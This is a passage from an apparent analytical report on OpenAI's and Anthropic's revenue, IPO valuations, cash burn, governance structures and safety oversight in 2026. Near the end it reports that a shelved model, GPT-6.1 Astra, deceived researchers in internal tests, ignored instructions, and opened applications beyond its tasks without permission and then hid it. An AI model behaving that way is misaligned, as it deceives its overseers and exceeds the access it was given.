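| The same, both gross | 22 | 26 |
| Latest run rate | 19 (October) | 25 (September) |

OpenAI was more expensive on every measure, though the run rates are a month apart and Anthropic's is an estimate by Sacra. The difference is surprising because the two companies grew at almost the same rate in the third quarter and Anthropic was much closer to making a profit. Investors may have valued ChatGPT's billion users highly, or expected OpenAI to keep catching up.

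The two companies' valuations are also set differently. Anthropic's share price reflects daily trading by thousands of investors. A private valuation like OpenAI's comes from negotiations with a few large backers. These investors often get rights that ordinary shareholders lack, such as being repaid first if the company is sold, and may accept a higher headline price in return. Many of OpenAI's backers also own its shares already, so they benefit when a new round values those shares more highly.

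The comparison had changed by early December, when Anthropic's share price of $119.68 valued it at about 32 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, a slightly higher multiple than OpenAI's. Neither company's profits alone come close to justifying such a value. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that companies in the Nasdaq-100 traded at an average of 34 times their past year's earnings and 25 times the coming year's. At those multiples, a company worth $1.5 trillion would need to earn $44 billion to $60 billion a year. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was equivalent to about $10 billion a year, before share-based pay, interest and taxes.

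### Does listing second help OpenAI?

Anthropic's IPO gives OpenAI's advisers a much closer comparison than SpaceX, which they relied on in June, when Altman refused to list at less than $1 trillion. OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue would have supported a valuation of about $885 billion at the ratio of valuation to revenue in Anthropic's IPO. The estimate is about $940 billion using run rates for both companies, and about $1.06 trillion counting both companies' cloud sales gross. A $1 trillion valuation was therefore within reach but not assured. At Anthropic's share price in early December, the first two methods would give about $1.3 trillion.

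These calculations assume that investors would pay as much for a dollar of OpenAI's revenue as for a dollar of Anthropic's. Listing second could make them less willing to do so. Anthropic spent less than it earned in the third quarter on an adjusted basis, while OpenAI spent more than two dollars for each dollar it earned. If OpenAI had listed first, it could have presented such losses as the normal cost of building advanced AI, but investors can now point to a larger competitor without them.

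Anthropic also set a standard for disclosure. It told investors how much revenue comes from usage and how much from subscriptions, how much its largest customers spend, how fast existing customers' spending grows, and when its commitments fall due. The SEC does not require all of these figures, but OpenAI would invite questions if it left any out. A precise split would be especially awkward for OpenAI if Brockman's business majority depended on a broad definition of "enterprise".

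OpenAI can learn from how Anthropic handled its SEC review. Patience had predicted in June that the SEC would look closely at whether Anthropic should count cloud sales gross. The SEC can publish its comment letters to Anthropic from about 17 December. Once it does, OpenAI's lawyers can read the staff's questions and Anthropic's answers, and revise their own draft before anyone outside sees it. Investors also accepted Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments when it disclosed them in detail, which should ease Friar's reported worry about the gap between OpenAI's own commitments and its revenue.

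Anthropic benefits from its head start more through the cash it raised than through prestige. It now has about $250 billion, before fees, to spend on computing, research and discounts for customers who sign long contracts. OpenAI had raised less than half that amount in March and was spending it quickly. The longer OpenAI waits to list, the more time Anthropic has to spend its money competing for business customers, the market where OpenAI most needs to grow.

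Anthropic and SpaceX together raised more than $175 billion from public investors within six months, and both found enough buyers in nervous markets, so competition for investors' money may matter less than it first appears. But most of Anthropic's shares have not yet come up for sale. If its lock-ups run for the usual 180 days, they will end in mid-May 2027, and employees and early investors will be free to sell many times as many shares as the company sold in November. OpenAI would probably want to avoid listing in the same weeks, so it would have to hurry to list by early spring or wait until at least the summer.

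## November and December 2026: OpenAI's sales stall

OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, but its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as at the end of September. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the flat run rate on 3 December, four weeks after Brockman told his audience in Napa that he felt very confident about the business. The run rate was also nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the fourth quarter, according to *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026).

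### A target of about $62 billion

If $50 billion was nearly 20% below OpenAI's target, the target was about $62 billion ($50 billion ÷ 0.8 = $62.5 billion). That fits the forecast it gave prospective investors in October of a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. Growing from $50 billion to $70 billion in three months requires growth of about 12% a month, which would have taken OpenAI to $62.6 billion at the end of November. With no growth in the first two months, it would need to grow 40% in December.

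Alternatively, $62 billion may have been the target for the end of December. In that case, OpenAI was already planning for less than it had told investors in October.

The $70 billion figure had been disputed before. On 29 September Axios reported that OpenAI's run rate was already close to $70 billion, but on 8 October the *Financial Times* put it at almost $50 billion. Accounts differ on whether the higher figure came from OpenAI. A Reuters story published by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, says OpenAI had signaled it to investors at a separate event, but a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI.

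Dina relays a third account, in which one investor made the estimate after Friar said the run rate had grown 70% since the end of June. The investor may have applied the 70% to the $40 billion that OpenAI reported in August, which gives $68 billion. Growth of 70% from the late June run rate of roughly $29 billion gives about $50 billion.

The August figure included OpenAI's share of Microsoft's sales through Azure, even though OpenAI had stopped receiving that share around April, a person with knowledge of the figure told The Information. The end of those payments also weakens estimates that add Azure sales to OpenAI's later revenue to match Anthropic's gross method.

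Even with a flat run rate, OpenAI would recognize $12.5 billion in revenue in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. That would bring its 2026 revenue to $34.9 billion. OpenAI recently told investors to expect $35 billion, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026). It could meet that forecast with almost no growth in its run rate after September, so it had probably lowered its expectations before the *Journal*'s story came out.

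OpenAI's forecast for 2027 is much harder to meet. The company expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion. Starting from a run rate of $50 billion, it would have to grow by about 11% every month and finish the year with a run rate of around $175 billion. OpenAI grew faster in the third quarter, by about 19% a month, but for only three months.

### Why sales stalled

The *Journal*'s sources put much of the blame on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Forlini reports that several early testers said publicly that they did not like it. One "genuinely hated" some aspects and would not recommend it for coding over Anthropic's Opus 5.5. He did think it excelled in a few areas, and was most impressed by its computer use, the ability to operate programs on a person's behalf, which he approvingly called "nuts."

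Coding accounts for most of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, so OpenAI could lose more from programmers preferring Opus than it gains from its model being good at computer use. But a few testers' posts are weak evidence of what companies in general thought of the model.

GPT-6.2 can also explain only part of the stall, because it came out in November and sales had not grown in October either. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October but shelved it after disappointing alignment tests. The businesses whose token bills Ramp tracks were also spending less on OpenAI in late October than a month earlier, as its prices fell.

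Consumers as well as businesses spent less than OpenAI expected in October and November, Faisal writes. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying subscribers in December, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026). It already had close to 100 million subscribers at the end of September. These are round figures, but they suggest that subscriptions had also nearly stopped growing.

Competition may make a recovery harder. Google released its well-received Neon model in late November, and Amazon released Ergo, its first open model, in the first days of December. Both arrived too late to explain much of the stall.

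### OpenAI's reply and its advertising business

In April, Altman and Friar had called a report of missed targets "ridiculous", but OpenAI's statement in December did not dispute the *Journal*'s figures. A spokesperson said that the enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, advertising was growing quickly and OpenAI was finding new business in areas such as cybersecurity. A source told CNBC that OpenAI "believes broader trend lines remain strong" (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*).

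Enterprise sales did grow, but before the stall began, so their growth doesn't rebut the report of a stall. Advertising is more relevant because it has kept growing. According to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, OpenAI first tested advertisements in February, and advertising revenue reached a run rate of $1 billion in August and $3 billion by early December. OpenAI planned to show advertisements more widely.

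That is still only 6% of OpenAI's total run rate, or about $2.70 a year for each weekly user who does not pay. Advertising would have to grow fivefold to close the $12 billion gap to the internal target by itself. Its growth also makes the flat total look slightly worse, because if the total includes advertising, any advertising revenue that OpenAI added after September must have replaced revenue lost elsewhere.

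Advertising is now large enough that how OpenAI classifies it could decide whether Brockman is right that most revenue comes from businesses. If OpenAI counts advertising as enterprise revenue, moving $3 billion to the consumer side would lower a 53% enterprise share to 47%.

The cybersecurity business is harder to assess because OpenAI has not given any revenue figures for it. OpenAI sells its cybersecurity products under a program called Daybreak and is preparing new models for this and other young markets.

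### Cash and commitments

OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In February, OpenAI had forecast $25 billion. It used only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves an average of almost $14 billion for each of the other three. 杨 attributes the increase mainly to contracts for computing power and to hardware development. OpenAI is designing its own AI chip, code-named Jalapeno, and a consumer device.

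OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, which would bring the two-year total to $85 billion. An earlier projection put the total at $90 billion, with most of the spending in 2027, so OpenAI seems to be spending much of the money sooner than planned. But the new figure for 2027 assumes that revenue triples.

박 reports that OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September. That exceeds the $87 billion that its March round provided without conditions, so some of the cash must predate the round or come from other sources.

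OpenAI's computing contracts are several times larger than its cash. The totals reported over the past year measure slightly different things:

| When | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Financial commitments that OpenAI had announced |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | Planned spending by 2030 |
| December 2026 | about $750 billion | Cost of computing contracts through 2030 |

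The February figure was a plan that OpenAI could change, while the latest figure covers contracts, many of which probably require payment even if OpenAI doesn't use the capacity. The reduction from $1.4 trillion was real, but OpenAI has since committed to spending more than the February figure.

Microsoft and Oracle could account for most of the $750 billion. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure services, and it has a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle, according to The Next Web. Some of those payments may come after 2030.

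Anthropic has to pay about $448 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030. OpenAI has committed to pay about two-thirds more over roughly the same years, although it earned about 40% less than Anthropic in the third quarter.

OpenAI expects to burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to a July presentation described in the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. If computing costs $750 billion over those years, revenue from customers has to cover at least the other $472 billion, excluding salaries. Revenue forecasts for 2026 and 2027 total $140 billion, so at least $332 billion would have to come in from 2028 to 2030.

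Borrowing could help, but it would be expensive because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

### How long the cash would last

If OpenAI burns $15 billion of its $130 billion in the fourth quarter, slightly more than its recent average, it will enter 2027 with roughly $115 billion. It forecasts $105 billion of revenue and $40 billion of cash burn for that year, which implies about $145 billion of spending.

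The estimates below leave out any new money. The first one uses OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 and then spreads the rest of the $278 billion evenly over 2028 to 2030, at about $64 billion a year. The others assume that OpenAI keeps burning cash at its 2027 pace:

| Assumption | Cash burn in 2027 | Cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue triples, as OpenAI forecasts | $40 billion | Early 2029 |
| Burn stays at $15 billion a quarter | $60 billion | Late 2028 |
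| Revenue stays at $50 billion, and OpenAI saves 40 cents for each dollar of missing revenue | $73 billion | Summer 2028 |
| Revenue stays at $50 billion, and spending goes ahead as planned | $95 billion | March 2028 |

In the third case, OpenAI needs less computing because it sells less. How much it could save depends on how firmly its contracts bind it. It would have to act many months before it ran out of cash, because suppliers and lenders would become nervous long before then.

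OpenAI can therefore get through 2027 without an IPO even if its sales do not grow. In April, an analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware warned that it could run out of cash by the middle of 2027 without more large investments. To run out by then, it would now have to spend $115 billion in six months. In the worst case in the table, though, OpenAI would enter 2028 with only about $20 billion, and would need to list, borrow or cut its spending before then. An IPO would also release Amazon's conditional $35 billion.

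### The funding round shrinks

In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. The effort was already falling short by 2 November, according to *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026). Kitson reports that OpenAI wanted to complete the round before Anthropic went public and was talking to SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and other existing investors.

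OpenAI missed that deadline. By the start of December, it had lowered the target to as much as $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and had given investors more time to commit. It had secured about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes the *Financial Times*. A financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy clients was interested and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

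Confusion over the run rate may have contributed to the lower valuation. With a run rate of $70 billion, a $1.4 trillion valuation was 20 times revenue, about the multiple Anthropic's investors had paid in May. With a run rate of $50 billion, it was 28 times revenue. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors told the *Financial Times* they were frustrated by how little they could see of OpenAI's finances and worried about how fast it was spending.

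OpenAI was also unlucky with its timing. AI shares had been falling for weeks over doubts about the industry's spending, and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections had raised fears of stricter regulation. Anthropic had to accept a lower valuation too, listing at $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion investors had first expected.

The $1.25 trillion valuation excludes the new money, 杨 reports. With the full $20 billion, OpenAI would be worth $1.27 trillion. The comparable figure in March was $852 billion, so investors who bought then would still have a paper gain of almost 50%.

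One investor in both companies thought even OpenAI's reduced valuation was too close to Anthropic's, and told the *Financial Times*, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another." The newspaper valued Anthropic at $1.4 trillion at the time, which would make OpenAI only 11% cheaper, but that figure does not seem to be fully diluted. Fully diluted, Anthropic was worth about $1.9 trillion on 30 November, so OpenAI was already about a third cheaper.

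### "Time-discounted revenue"

On 3 December, Brockman sent OpenAI's staff a memo about preparing for the IPO. He told them that the company's "north star" would now be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of users, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). The memo was probably not a response to the *Journal*'s report, which came out only that evening, but Brockman presumably knew that sales were behind target. Bloomberg obtained the memo and published its contents on 4 December.

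Time-discounted revenue is what a company's expected future sales are worth today. A dollar expected in two years counts for less than a dollar expected next month. If a company expects a project to bring in revenue R after t years and uses a yearly discount rate r, the project's discounted revenue is R ÷ (1 + r)^t.

The choice of rate can decide which project wins. Suppose OpenAI can assign a team either to a feature that will bring in $100 million in six months or to a product that will bring in $130 million in two years:

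| Yearly discount rate | $100 million in six months | $130 million in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $95 million | $107 million |
| 20% | $91 million | $90 million |
| 40% | $85 million | $66 million |

The slower product is the better choice at 10%, the two are almost equal at 20%, and the quick feature is clearly better at 40%. None of the published accounts of the memo gives OpenAI's rate, but Brockman's other instructions imply a high one. He wrote that "two years is an eternity in AI" and that most projects should aim for a shorter period, such as six months.

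Projects that begin now and meet Brockman's horizon of six months from the memo would start to bring in money by early June 2027. According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of that year, so investors would be deciding what the company is worth at around the same time.

Brockman told staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and not to rely on "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue". Only about one in 12 of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, which supports his point. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI still wants more users, and its growing advertising business gives free users some value to the company.

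He made exceptions for some long-term work. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI will continue to invest in using AI to develop drugs and in keeping its general reasoning models among the best available. OpenAI expects those models to be the most important basis of its revenue over the next two years, so the second exception is a smaller departure from the new rule than it may seem.

The measure's obvious weakness is that it ignores costs. A project that earns $100 million and costs $200 million to run scores as well as one that earns the same amount and costs $10 million. Brockman addressed this only indirectly. He argued that efficiency also drives revenue, because OpenAI can use the computing power it saves for work that customers pay for (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). That holds while OpenAI has more demand than computing power, but if sales have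 stalled for lack of demand, spare capacity will not increase them.

The memo changed OpenAI's priorities for the second time in nine months. In March, Simo had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business customers. Brockman's instruction is broader, since any product, including consumer advertising, can qualify if it makes money soon enough.

He was more definite about the listing than he had been in Napa, though he gave no date. "We're going to become a public company," he wrote, and he expected closer scrutiny of OpenAI's business figures as a result.

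### The fall in AI shares on 4 December

US technology shares fell sharply the day after the *Journal*'s report. The Nasdaq Composite lost 2.37% and the broader S&P 500 lost 1.47%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

Nvidia had the largest effect on the indexes and had problems of its own, although Xinhua blames OpenAI in its headline. Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report with the SEC. Deutscher notes that the SEC was already looking into possible accounting issues at the company. The day before, senators had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hostile questions about the suspected diversion of its chips. Nvidia's shares had lost 27% over the previous month, according to 中财网's *OpenAI收入零增长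 AI股回调 英伟达跌超7%* (2026).

There was other bad news that day. US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 85,000. Bitcoin fell more than 4% as investors worried that quantum computers might break its security, which may have made them more cautious in general, according to 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 AI芯片股领跌美股市场* (2026).

April offers a useful comparison. The *Journal* had reported then that OpenAI was missing its targets, including a goal of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, and shares in its suppliers fell:

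| Company | Late April | 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | −7.7% | more than −7% |
| CoreWeave | −7.4% | −12% |
| Nvidia | −2% to −6% | −7.8% |
| Broadcom | −2% to −6% | almost −8% |
| Anthropic | not listed | +4% |

Oracle, which depends heavily on its contract with OpenAI, fell about as much in December as in April, which suggests the news about OpenAI was enough to explain the December fall. Nvidia fell more than it had in April, probably because of its late filing.

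The fall in shares of CoreWeave, which rents AI computing power to OpenAI and others, is harder to interpret because its smaller competitors Nebius and Iren fell almost as much, by 11% each. Investors may have been worried about companies that rent out AI computers in general, and OpenAI's weak sales would have been only one reason.

The rise in Anthropic's shares is the clearest sign that investors were not simply giving up on AI models. They may have concluded that Anthropic was winning the business OpenAI had failed to win, or that OpenAI would be a less dangerous rival if it were short of money. Deutscher suggests that OpenAI's smaller funding round may have looked like good news for Anthropic. One day's trading is not enough to tell which explanation is right, especially so soon after Anthropic's listing.

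### What the stall does to OpenAI's readiness

The procedural steps of an IPO do not depend on sales growth. Auditors can approve the accounts of a company that has missed its targets, and none of the December reports mentions a problem with OpenAI's audit or SEC review. The plan to list in the first half of 2027 is also more specific than anything Brockman said in Napa.

OpenAI's forecasting looks less ready. It missed an internal target by nearly 20% within two months, after telling investors to expect fast growth. A public company that did this would have to explain the miss to thousands of shareholders, and its shares would probably fall the same day. The dispute over whether OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion or $70 billion raises a similar concern, though publishing the S-1, with its audited revenue, would at least resolve that.

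The stall does much more damage to OpenAI's commercial readiness. Two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI might have to go public at less than $1.25 trillion unless the mood around AI improves quickly, according to Dina. An IPO at $1 trillion would still meet the condition Altman set in June. But investors who join the current round at a $1.27 trillion valuation would then lose about 21%, which helps explain why so few want to join.

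OpenAI has enough cash to wait for a better price, but its accounts may give it a reason to list early in 2027. Even if the run rate stays at $50 billion, revenue for the last quarter of 2026 will be about 25% higher than for the quarter before, and a prospectus published in late winter could end with that quarter's results. By the summer, investors would also expect results for the first quarter of 2027. Without a recovery, revenue for that quarter would again be about $12.5 billion, no higher than in the quarter before.

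## What a listing changes for control and safety

People who buy OpenAI's shares in an IPO will get a claim on its profits but little say in how it is run. At most listed companies, shareholders elect the directors, who can replace the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic each let a body with a public mission choose most or all of the directors, partly so that someone can put safety ahead of sales. A listing will test whether these bodies can still do that when delaying a model can cost shareholders billions of dollars.

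### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic has five classes of stock, but the public can buy only Class A, which carries one vote per share. Two special shares have far more power, although neither carries any claim on profits:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors.
- A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors.

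Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's Class A shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote, however many the company issues. An investor who bought a tenth of those shares would have about 5% of the vote. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly 9% of the fully diluted company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the founders with less than 2% of Anthropic between them but still a majority of the general vote.

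Two rules limit the founders' power. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the Class F vote splits the same way as the Class A vote, so Class A holders decide the matter. The Class F share also lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

The Trust has five seats, one of them empty. The trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The lawyers who designed the Trust described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as a group of experts in AI and ethics. None of the four is mainly known for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not a safety body.

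It is less clear who can overrule the Trust. In June, before the S-1 was public, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said that a supermajority of investors could abolish it. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Fried called this "kill switch" a useful check on the trustees. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the Trust if they act with the employees, who have their own class of voting stock. Outside investors therefore seem to have lost much of the influence Fried described. Control over the trustees now lies largely with people who work at Anthropic and own a lot of its stock.

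Investors have often accepted such terms. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the US had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that founder control raises returns, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand it. Still, weak voting rights alone are unlikely to deter buyers of OpenAI's stock.

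### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of OpenAI through a special class of stock, so its control does not depend on how much of the company it owns. It held 26% after the 2025 recapitalization. The $122 billion funding round would reduce that to about 22% if OpenAI issued new shares for all of the money and the Foundation bought none.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee the Foundation because it is a charity. Both made their consent to the recapitalization depend on conditions, which appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

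- On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only its mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair can attend OpenAI's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.
- OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors.
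- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission.

The notice gives the attorney general time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court. The memorandum does not include an explicit veto.

On paper, OpenAI's safety rules are stricter than Anthropic's:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
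| Who chooses the directors | The Trust chooses most; shareholders elect the rest, with 50.1% of the vote held by the founders | The Foundation chooses all |
| That body's financial stake | None | About 22% of the company |
| What directors must consider on safety | The mission, shareholders' interests and the people affected | Only the mission |
| Power to stop a release | Through the directors the Trust elects | Directly, through the Foundation's safety committee |

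The Foundation's 22% stake in OpenAI could weaken those rules. At the $1.25 trillion valuation in the current funding round, the stake is worth about $275 billion, so a 20% fall in the share price would cost the charity about $55 billion. The Foundation's directors have to ignore such a loss when they decide on safety, but they also need the money for its charitable work, a conflict that Anthropic's trustees do not face.

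Critics doubt that the Foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Fried has similar doubts, saying that Altman selected the company's current board and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on it. Delaware required that at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, be off the company's board by late October 2026. The campaign group Not For Private Gain, however, welcomed the mission-only rule as "a critical foundational requirement".

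Weissman's claim doesn't account for November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors used their power to fire Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned, and the directors who had worried most about safety lost their seats. Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, conclude from this that directors who defend a mission against investors can end up damaging the mission.

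They compare it to the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, on social questions. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months, and in 2022 it gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream. Two failures are a small sample, but in both, legal control was not enough once employees or owners resisted. A listing would give OpenAI's employees a more direct reason to resist a costly safety decision, since they could see its effect on their shares every day.

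### What only OpenAI's S-1 can settle

OpenAI has not said which class of stock it would sell to the public or what voting rights it would carry. The California memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole" but does not use that word for its power to remove them, so other shareholders may have some say in removals. The memorandum's clause on stock that votes on directors also lets OpenAI authorize more Class B shares without the Foundation's approval, which is hard to reconcile with a sole power of appointment. OpenAI will have to explain this in its S-1.

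OpenAI could also follow Anthropic and give Altman or other executives extra votes. Those votes would matter less than at Anthropic while the Foundation appoints the whole board, but could become decisive if it gave up that right. The memorandum leaves that choice to the Foundation's directors.

The conditions could change before a listing. Fried said in June that if OpenAI struggled to get a reasonable valuation because of its structure, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI has since lowered the valuation it is seeking from private investors, though the reports attribute this to its finances and the market, not its structure.

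### The argument that a listing speeds up releases

Several people close to the two companies have treated shareholder pressure as a real danger. Anthropic prepared extra votes for its founders to help insulate them from it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), argues that founder control could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns but would also concentrate authority in a few people. Altman gave unfinished work on safety and alignment as a reason not to list in 2026.

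The pressure would come mainly through quarterly results. Suppose a new model would add $0.5 billion of revenue a month, and extra safety tests delay its release by six weeks within a quarter. OpenAI would lose $0.75 billion of sales that quarter, or 6% of the $12.5 billion it can expect at its current pace. Analysts would notice the shortfall immediately, but the accounts would not show any accident the tests had prevented.

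Special voting shares protect executives from dismissal but not from a falling share price. Both companies pay their employees partly in shares, so a long slump makes it harder to keep staff. It also makes new capital more expensive. Anthropic's founders each owned stock worth about $29 billion in early December, so a 10% fall would cost each founder almost $3 billion on paper, although they have pledged to give most of their stock away.

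Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's wish to attract investors has already affected how it presents itself. In his view, the company played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it would sound as normal as possible in its S-1. He does not show that the wish to attract investors changed any decision about a model.

Competition creates much of the same pressure without a listing. While still private, Anthropic acknowledged in its September draft prospectus that it had to keep releasing models to remain competitive and that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will take the other steps in the "Pacing the Frontier"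 proposal only if the whole industry does. If rivals set the pace, keeping Anthropic or OpenAI private would not slow it much.

### The case that public companies are safer

Shareholders may have their own reasons to want caution. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes describes dangerous behavior by AI agents as an operational risk that grows as the agents gain access to real systems. It can hurt investors through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and the loss of business customers' trust. This argument is stronger for failures that harm customers than for harm to the rest of society, because the company might never have to pay for most of that wider harm.

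A listed company also has to be more careful about what it says. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in an IPO can sue the company over a false or misleading statement of an important fact in its prospectus, without proving intent to deceive. The usual legal protection for forecasts does not cover IPOs. A private company can also face fraud claims, but only from a much smaller group of investors, who usually have to prove intent. The greater legal risk of a listing should discourage executives from exaggerating how safe their models are, but it does not require them to make the models safer.

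Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so directors who accept lower profits for the sake of the mission have some legal protection. Anthropic has to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Axios suggested in June that this requirement could lead some investors to discount its stock.

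Listing makes that duty easier to enforce. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a private company can sue directors for failing to balance these interests only if they together own at least 2% of its shares, a stake worth about $25 billion at OpenAI's current valuation. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. However, courts give directors wide discretion, and people who own no shares can't bring such a case.

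The most practical argument for listing may be that it raises money. A company with plenty of cash can afford to hold back a model for months, unlike one that is about to run out. Anthropic's founders presented the IPO as a step toward reducing the risks of AI, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). But nothing obliges Anthropic to spend the proceeds on reducing those risks, and its commitments to buy computing power are several times larger than its cash.

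### The shelved GPT-6.1

In September 2026, while trying to raise $30 billion and preparing for an IPO, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a major release planned for October. It had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

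The decision is good evidence against the idea that a company seeking investors will release whatever it has ready. But OpenAI had less to lose by giving up one model then than it would have had in late November, when sales had stalled. It had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two smaller models, Sol and Luna, shortly before the cancellation, and its run rate had risen by 70% in three months.

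GPT-6.1's faults gave OpenAI a commercial reason for caution as well as a safety one, because few businesses want an agent that opens applications without permission and then hides it. A model that customers like but that endangers other people would be a harder test of OpenAI's caution. GPT-6 Astra came closer to that case, as the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own framework. With the right tools, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released it anyway, with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

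Whether the Foundation's safety committee was involved is also unclear from the accounts of the cancellation. Weissman's claim that the nonprofit's control is illusory would be much harder to defend if the committee stopped the release. If managers decided on their own, the committee's power has still not been tested.

In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. This is the company's own account, but it supports the view that OpenAI was accepting real delays. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, so customers waited only weeks for a successor. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources blamed much of the later sales shortfall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and did not attribute it to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 or to safety delays in general.

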